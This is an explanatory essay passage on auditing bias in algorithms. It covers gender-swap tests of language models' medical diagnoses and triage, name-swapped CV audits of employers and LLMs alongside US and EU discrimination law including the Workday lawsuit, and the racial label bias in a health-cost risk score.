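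Krieger and colleagues also swapped the gender in 50 real hospital notes and asked GPT-4o for the ten most likely diagnoses. The rank of the true diagnosis changed significantly in 11 notes, and was worse for the female version in eight of them and better in three. For an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, the average rank was 9.1 for women and 6.2 for men.

They counted this lower ranking as lower accuracy for women, without allowing for prevalence. But aneurysms of this kind are much more common in men, so a perfect predictor would also rank them lower for a woman with the same note, and it would score worse on this test as a result. In four of the 11 notes, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for women, and in one of them the true diagnosis was a type of heart attack. Prevalence is a less convincing justification for that difference.

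Sometimes the direction of the effect alone shows that reliance on gender is unwarranted. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, language models diagnosed anorexia less often in women than in men with the same description (odds ratio 0.43), although the typical patient is female. Each case allowed only one diagnosis, so another diagnosis may have displaced anorexia. In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, the Isabel Healthcare checker ranked a heart attack first for a man with chest pressure and third for a woman with the same symptom. Without chest pressure, the ranks were reversed. A lower rate of heart attacks in women could explain the first result but not, by itself, the second.

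### Evidence from clinicians

Clinicians' answers to both versions of a case offer another standard. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced MedPerturb's medical students with ten physicians and asked the same three questions about a larger set of cases. Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw two versions of one case. The table shows how often answers about whether the patient should be seen in person matched the physicians' majority answer on the original version.

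| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |

Most of the models shifted their answers more than the physicians did. But swapping the patient's gender and removing it had similar effects, which suggests that much of the shift is a reaction to edited text. There was no control that only paraphrased the questions to check this.

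One model, MedGemma, was less accurate on cases whose original patient was a woman. The gap remained after the swap, when the same cases described men, so it probably comes from the cases and not from the stated gender.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority judgement was the same for both versions. For these cases, that judgement implies that the correct effect is zero. Averaged over the gender and tone edits, the models' accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points, while the physicians' changed by 0.8. The physicians' accuracy was stable partly because of how the researchers chose the cases.

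This selection also discards the cases that could show warranted reliance on gender. In roughly 10% to 23% of cases, the physicians' majority changed when the gender was swapped or removed. Some of these changes may be correct responses to sex, and others may come from disagreement between different physicians. Having several groups of physicians judge the same version would show how much disagreement to expect. An auditor could then compare the models' changes, including their direction, with the physicians' changes in each case.

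Clinical standards can be wrong too. In the chest-pain trial, the guideline put 130 patients, 89 of them women, in groups with a 5–15% probability of disease, but scans found disease in more than 15% of each group. A model that matched the guideline exactly would underestimate the risk in these groups.

### A warranted diagnosis and a doubtful referral

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, shows that reliance on gender can be reasonable in one part of an answer and doubtful in another. Wong described the same patient to three models, with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 97% of 25-year-old men to the emergency department but only 7% of 25-year-old women. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 67% and 7%. At age 65, none of the three models showed a gap between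 men and women.

For young women, the models tended to settle on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain with no known cause. Five to nine times as many women as men have it, mostly women of childbearing age, so naming it more often for young women is warranted. For young men, the models more often mentioned a possible tumour as well. Wong argues that the difference in referral is an error because both conditions need urgent investigation, and idiopathic intracranial hypertension can cause permanent loss of sight.

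Wong did not consult clinicians and acknowledges that the data can't show which referral rate is closer to correct. Some of the answers that sent women to an ordinary doctor also called for urgent evaluation. To settle this, we would need to know how often young women and young men with these symptoms have a condition that can't wait. If the risk is high enough in both groups to justify an emergency visit, gender should not affect the referral, even though it should have a large effect on the diagnosis.

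## Swapped names on CVs: what a discrimination audit shows

How much a medical model should respond to a patient's sex depends on how common the disease is in each sex. In hiring, however, American and European law generally forbid decisions based on race or sex, even where these would help predict job performance. An auditor can therefore test for discrimination by measuring only how race or sex affects the decision. Economists were measuring this effect in human employers long before companies used language models to screen applicants.

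### The employer in place of the model

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented CVs. They randomly gave each CV a name typical of white or Black Americans and recorded whether the employer called back to offer an interview. CVs with white names got 50% more callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. An applicant with a white name needed to send about ten CVs for each callback, and one with a Black name about fifteen.

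This is a model effect with the employer as the model. If f is the employer's decision, X the CV and C the name, the experiment estimates

E[f(X) | do(C=Black name)] − E[f(X) | do(C=white name)],

which is about −0.032. The researchers couldn't send one employer the same CV under two names without arousing suspicion, so they relied on the random assignment of names and compared the callback rates of the two groups of CVs.

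The name also affected how employers responded to an applicant's qualifications. According to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised experiments, better CVs got 30% more callbacks than weaker ones if they had a white name, but had no significant advantage if they had a Black name. Employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity" in the advertisement discriminated as much as the others.

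Gao and colleagues report that a later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, still found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names.

### Audits of language models that disagree

An auditor can give a language model the same CV twice, changing only the name. Gao and colleagues matched four such pairs of invented CVs to each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The table gives the results for five models, where a positive number means the model favoured white or male applicants.

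| Model | White minus Black, in points | Male minus female, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured white names. All the later models favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

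Llama 3.1 8B gave the two names different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Given the gap of 3.01 points, the answers must have favored the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white name in about 1,460. Many of the differences may be ones that any change of name would cause, as in the comparisons of gender swaps with paraphrases, but these should largely cancel out in the gap.

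Other audits had different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit with 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured the names of white women. In another, with 42 prompt templates, models gave the least favourable advice to people with names associated with Black women.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no effect from swapping names. The study put 12 CVs under 40 names each, with five names for every combination of sex and four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian), and did the same for loan applications and emergency patients. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the cases from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four at a time. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant.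 In the yes-or-no format, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and its interval included zero.

### Why they disagree

Changing only the model can reverse the result. Using the same prompt and CVs, Gao and colleagues found gaps ranging from +2.12 to −3.01 points across models. They suspect that developers' post-training first overcorrected an earlier bias and then became more precise. This is plausible, but they didn't test any model before and after post-training. Size or some other difference may matter too, since the larger Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only −0.16.

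The result can also depend on what the model is asked to do. Vohra and Ravikiran mention a study in which models favoured some groups when comparing candidates for a job but penalised them when setting salaries one at a time. An earlier audit of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it in any of them.

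The rankings show how the test itself can produce the result. When the four candidates had the same CV under different names, the models always declared a tie, and they did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. These ties are therefore not evidence about the effect of race. When the candidates had different qualifications, only 2% of the models' unprompted answers mentioned fairness. In those rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as that of any group's names.

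An audit can also reintroduce the confounding it should remove. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for part of their data, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points, but the Black names in that part happened to be on weaker CVs. Comparing names on the same CVs reduced the loss to 0.01.

The results of the two 2026 studies are closer than they first appear. In the ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for Black names, 0.047 points on the five-point scale, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found for recent models. Their yes-or-no result is based on only 12 CVs, and a name can reverse a decision only if the CV is near the borderline, which few of the 12 may have been. To check that they could detect bias, they also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The evidence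 rules out large gaps in the models they tested, but small ones remain possible, and a gap of one percentage point would change 10,000 decisions in a million.

### From an effect on the decision to a verdict

An audit of this kind shows that the decision depends on the name, for the names, CVs and instructions that the auditor used. The applicants don't exist, so there is no data on their job performance (Y), and the audit cannot estimate a world effect of race or an association between race and performance.

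The verdict of discrimination rests on the finding that the name changes the decision and the norm that a person's race should not affect it. In hiring, this norm takes the place of the claim about the world that the invariance test needed in the X-ray audits, that a side marker doesn't affect the correct diagnosis. An advantage for Black names also violates this norm, and Gao and colleagues argue that a screening program fails equal treatment if it favours either group.

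An employer might reply that race or sex does predict something that matters to the business. The United States Supreme Court addressed this argument in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department paid men and women the same monthly pension but took 15% more from women's wages to fund it (appeals court opinion, Justia). It did so because women live longer on average, which nobody disputed.

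Suppose retired men draw the pension for 20 years on average and women for 23. Ignoring interest, women's pensions cost 15% more, and a formula that charges women 15% more predicts each group's average cost exactly. By the standard for the chest-pain model, this formula relies on sex the right amount.

The Court held that it broke Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. According to Justia's summary, the test was whether an employer treats a person in a way that would be different "but for that person's sex". The statute protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man. Those women had taken home less pay because of their sex and would never get the money back. In the text on Leagle, the Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disqualifying a person who doesn't fit it. The Court gave the example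 of a job that requires height, where an employer may reject short applicants but may not reject a tall woman because women are shorter on average.

Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on this part of the ruling. He argued that relying on the tables was rational, because insurers had repeatedly confirmed the statistics and no employer can know when a particular worker will die (text on Cetient). Another objection is that if women draw pensions for longer, equal contributions and equal monthly payments mean that men or the employer cover the difference. These arguments are about whether the norm is a good one. The ruling didn't depend on any mistake in the tables, so better data would not have saved the plan.

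In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983, opinion on Justia), the Supreme Court held that an employer also may not offer women smaller monthly pensions than men for equal contributions. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result for insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011), striking down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on reliable statistics.

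Title VII permits an employer to choose by sex in the rare cases where the job requires it, as with some acting roles, but it has no such exception for race.

### Two legal tests

American law has two main tests for discrimination at work, and they concern different quantities. The disparate treatment test is whether the employer treated a person differently because of race, sex or another protected attribute. Its "but for" question concerns a narrow version of the model effect, in which the attribute changes and the qualifications stay fixed. With the synthetic CVs, changing gender together with its consequences also changed the applicant's education, whereas a court deciding a disparate treatment claim would want the effect of gender with education unchanged.

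Disparate impact concerns rules that don't mention the attribute but exclude one group more often than another. A claim starts by comparing the share of each group that gets through, which measures an association between group and decision. If the gap is large enough, the employer has to show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicants can still win by showing that an equally good rule would exclude fewer of them and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

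An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 in A and 300 in B have a gap of more than a year in their employment. The first program rejects everyone with a gap. The second uses names to accept equal numbers from each group. It accepts 800 of the 900 people in A without a gap, all 700 in B without one, and 100 of the 300 in B with one, choosing at random where it accepts only some.

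| | Accepted, group A | Accepted, group B | Effect of changing an A name to a B name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that rejects gaps | 90% | 70% | 0 |
| Program that uses names | 80% | 80% | +16 points |

A name audit would find no problem with the first program, yet B's acceptance rate is 0.78 times A's. American enforcement agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Whether the program is lawful then depends on whether a gap in employment predicts bad work in this job. The second program uses names in its decisions, but a comparison of acceptance rates would show no problem. A B name raises the chance of acceptance by 11 points for the 80% of applicants without a gap and by 33 points for the 20% with one, which accounts for the 16 points.

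Job-relatedness is a question about the world, but the concept is the employment gap, not race. The employer has to show that people with a gap do worse on the job, which is normally just an association. It doesn't have to show that time out of work makes anyone a worse employee. Neither test is about how race or sex affects performance.

### The law in late 2026

Both tests remain part of American federal law, but the government has stopped enforcing one of them, disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that an executive order of April 23, 2025 told the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to eliminate disparate impact from their enforcement. The Commission also deleted its guidance on assessing the impact of hiring algorithms. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can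 still sue.

The main test of those rights is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software handles job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Workday had argued that the law covers employers and not software vendors, but Lin found it plausible that the company acted as the employers' agent. She cited *Manhart* for the principle that an employer cannot avoid liability by delegating its functions.

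In May 2025 Lin let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In March 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reported, she ruled that the federal age-discrimination law allows job applicants, not only employees, to bring disparate-impact claims. In June, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she allowed claims under California law, as well as a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment.

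Workday's public defence is that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If true, this answers an accusation of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, since the first program in the example above also looks only at qualifications. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this. A program trained that way could favour people who resemble current staff without receiving anyone's race.

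The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's reply of November 10. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causes and could not analyse age because the data contain no ages.

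Workday also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is at best a weak estimate of the software's own effect, because employers chose whether to use the features and the applicants are not a random sample. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

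New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would catch the first program in the example but not the second. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,500 a day, and that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

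European Union law also has two tests. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a ground such as race or sex, and it doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The first corresponds roughly to disparate treatment and the second to disparate impact.

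The EU's AI Act adds to these rules. It classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which, according to Gao and colleagues, means they require conformity assessments and continued monitoring. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

### Can anyone change only race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the reasoning behind such audits in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Kohler-Hausmann argues that race consists of a position in society, with the history, relationships and treatment that come with it, rather than a separate property attached to an otherwise complete person. On this view, no two people can be identical except for race, as the pair in an audit seem to be, and it is unclear what someone would be switching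 if they removed all of these and changed "race" alone.

The objection also matters in practice, because the same CV under two names may not be the same evidence about two people. A degree from an expensive college might impress a reader more if the name suggests that the applicant had fewer advantages. An auditor must also decide which facts to hold fixed, and every choice implies a view of which facts are legitimate qualifications and which are part of race. An audit that leaves an employment gap on both CVs in effect treats the gap as a legitimate reason for rejection. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that "discrimination" is a moral term as well as a descriptive one, and that the size of a causal effect cannot settle whether the term applies.

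Defenders of audits can reply that the experiment changes a name, which anyone can do. The employer never meets an applicant and sees only a signal, and the experiment measures the effect of that signal. Feder and colleagues reported the same proposal for dealing with race as a cause. The reply secures the finding that callbacks depended on the name, whatever race is. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because concluding that race had an effect requires knowing what the name means to the people who read it, and the experiment can't supply that knowledge, just as it can't supply the norm.

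Names can also convey social class. If employers avoided Lakisha because they thought she was poor, they might treat a white applicant with a poor-sounding name the same way. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were reacting to class. If employers guessed class from names, a prosperous address should help Black applicants more than white ones, because it would correct the guess. J-PAL reports that a better neighbourhood helped white applicants but gave Black applicants no larger benefit.

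The question is more open for language models. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from the class associations of the names. They also didn't measure whether the models linked each name to the intended group, so a small effect might mean only that the names signaled the group weakly.

Different names for the same group may have different effects, as may different wordings of a gender swap. Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the statistical literature: specifying the change more narrowly, testing whether the effect is stable across many versions, or estimating an average over versions. In a CV audit, the first means reporting the effect of particular names. For the second, an auditor could use Black and white names, with some in each group associated with richer people and some with poorer people, and see whether the gap varies with race, class or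 both.

Names are also only one of the signals of identity on a real CV. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* mentions research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research in which nine models could infer demographic identity from CVs without names. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. An audit that changed only his name would not detect a program's penalty for the college, because both versions of the CV would list it.

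## A health-cost score: when the label is not the thing of interest

The hiring audits had no data on how applicants would have performed. The developers of a widely used American health score had plenty of outcome data, but they trained the score to predict health costs, which were not the outcome of interest.

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial scores to identify the patients who seem to need them most. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of these scores with unusual access to its inputs, its label and the patients' medical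 records.

The sample was the primary-care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. Each patient got a new score every year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

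Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

The label explains this. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' costs that year were $5,147 and white patients' were $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. So at equal scores, the groups' costs differed by only 3% or 4%.

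Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions as white patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and child care may still have kept some from getting care, and that mistrust and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may matter too. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white patient to cost as much, so an accurate prediction of cost gives the same score to two patients who are not equally sick.

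### Two world effects

Y is the recorded label, here cost, and Y* is what it stands for, here the need for care. There are then two world effects, one on Y and one on Y*, each with the same formula as before.

In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients on average (1.90 versus 1.20), but their average costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 versus $7,540). *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference abstract on the same research, attributes the small cost gap to two opposing effects. Black patients' greater illness raises their costs, and lower spending at equal illness reduces them. Since the lower spending reduces their average costs by $1,801 and the remaining gap is $902, the extra illness must add about $2,703.

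These are differences between groups, but suppose for illustration that they are effects of race. Suppose also that each patient's spending is the same every year and that a simplified score returns last year's spending, so it predicts cost perfectly. The table starts from the file of an average white patient.

| What changes in the file | Chronic conditions | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
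| Nothing | 1.20 | $7,540 | |
| Race field only | 1.20 | $7,540 | 0 |
| Race, and spending at the same level of illness | 1.20 | $5,739 | −$1,801 |
| Race, spending and illness | 1.90 | $8,442 | +$902 |
| Illness only | 1.90 | $10,243 | +$2,703 |

Changing only the race field doesn't change the score, because the field is not an input. The model effect, as defined at the start, lets everything that race affects change too, as in the synthetic CVs. That effect is +$902. The effect on the label is also +$902, so an auditor comparing the two would find perfect agreement. But the same extra illness in a white patient would raise the score by $2,703, three times as much.

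A score can thus be unaffected by the race field and match its label perfectly, yet still put a Black patient $1,801 below an equally ill white one. Kusner and Loftus likewise warn, in a 2020 essay reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that experiments which change only a name can underestimate discrimination. When access to care is unrecorded, they want the modeller to state how ethnicity might affect access and how access might affect costs.

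### What an auditor can learn by querying the score

An auditor who can only submit files and read scores can establish that race is not an input. The auditor can also lower the spending in a file by $1,801, leave the diagnoses unchanged and see how far the score falls. But the auditor would need patients' records to show that Black patients have lower spending at the same level of illness. The auditor would also need insurance claims to check the score against later costs, and a measure of health that the developer did not use as the label to check it against need.

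Tools for explaining models have the same limit. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that these tools would probably show that cost matters to this algorithm without revealing the unequal access to care behind the costs.

On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, which Government Technology identified as the product in the study. They told the company to stop using it unless it could show that the algorithm "does not rely on racial biases or perpetuate racially disparate impacts". Leaving race out of the inputs is relevant to the first part of that demand, but disparate impact depends on which patients are selected. The regulators objected that relying on past spending favoured white patients, who had had better access to care, according to the letter as quoted by the AI Incident Database.

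### Which inputs to remove

In a guide for organisations that use such algorithms, Obermeyer and co-authors advise examining the target rather than the inputs. They reason, as quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that an algorithm with a biased proxy as its target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include", but that race may be a useful input if the target is the ideal one.

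Leaving race out of a risk model can hurt the group this is meant to protect. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a model without race underestimated risk for Black participants, partly because the quality of family-history data differed between racial groups. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk, and 74.4% when the model was also given race.

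*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) concludes that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some predictors can make a tool both more accurate and more equitable. The paper trained simple and complex models to predict cost, using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, and tested whether the models found the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

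In the simplified score, a cost model that uses only the number of chronic conditions must give equally ill patients the same score. A model that also uses last year's spending can distinguish the patients who tend to get less care, and it ranks them lower. In this example, removing past spending helps, but removing race has no effect.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, all without race, that differed only in their label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

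| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The racial make-up of the group changed far more than the models' performance did, with the share of Black patients almost doubling between the first label and the last.

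The study's most quoted result is a larger increase. Among patients above the 97th percentile of the commercial score, 17.7% were Black, and in a simulation that corrected the bias, this rose to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses patients had in the year the score was predicting, which cannot be known when the score is calculated, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

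The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The study reports the combined label as an experiment and a plan for later versions, so it does not show that hospitals received a corrected score.

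Doctors had the final say on most places in the program but did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from the same score bands. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from those bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Is illness the right target?

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, because the program is partly meant to save money, costs are easy to measure, and the industry's own comparison of ten such algorithms judged them by how well they predicted cost. The costs were recorded correctly, and the conference abstract attributes the bias to the choice of label, not its measurement. The argument for a health label is that these programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and even increase some kinds of spending,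 such as primary care.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A hospital needs to know how much the program would help each patient, just as the invented hospital needed to know how much intensive care would lower each patient's risk. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but the study does not test this. The count also depends on diagnosis, and people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded conditions. Black patients in the sample averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.94, so the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one.

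*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) also calls the count an imperfect target. Its re-analysis of the released data treated high cost as a test for a high number of conditions, and found that the test's error rates differed substantially between patients in the program and patients outside it. A correction for these errors estimated on one group may therefore be wrong for the other. The error rates may differ because the program itself changes costs or health, though Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect on health.

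Another objection is that the evidence is narrow. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the study covers one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data largely resolve the concern about using a single centre. On the concern about using a single algorithm, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained their own models on a nationally representative survey and found that these inherited the bias too. The size of the gap probably varies between hospitals and algorithms.

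### An audit from 2026

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, studied the score again using the public version of the data, which Obermeyer and colleagues generated artificially from the real records to protect privacy. This version has 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them for Black patients. Modenesi and colleagues converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then sorted patients into five groups by the medical features that predict illness, without using race or sex.

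Over all patients, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, because its errors for different groups cancelled out. It predicted 0.78 too few for one group, which made up a third of the patient-years and was mostly patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. It predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the other four groups.

The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white ones fell in the group that the score underestimated for everybody. Within that group, the gap was still 0.61. Making the score more accurate for the sickest patients of both races would therefore reduce the difference without removing it.

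Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in the label, one on cost and one on conditions. The gap between Black and white patients was 0.47 conditions smaller for the conditions model, though a gap of about 0.13 remained. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. The conditions model showed no such gap.

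Because the data are artificial, these figures describe the released file, not the original patients. Modenesi and colleagues also warn that an audit against the recorded outcome can't detect bias in that outcome. Their audit worked because the file contained a better measure of need alongside the costs.

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends looking for such a measure before a score goes into use. The developer and the health system would link insurance claims to clinical records, ask what the label measures and for whom, and compare each group's scores with its health. After deployment, the health system would regularly report each group's enrolment relative to its clinical need, since groups selected in equal numbers may not enrol at equal rates.

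*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes a check on the label that needs only a small sample. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels for 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, balanced by race, to find the label with the least racial bias. This method can choose only among outcomes already recorded.
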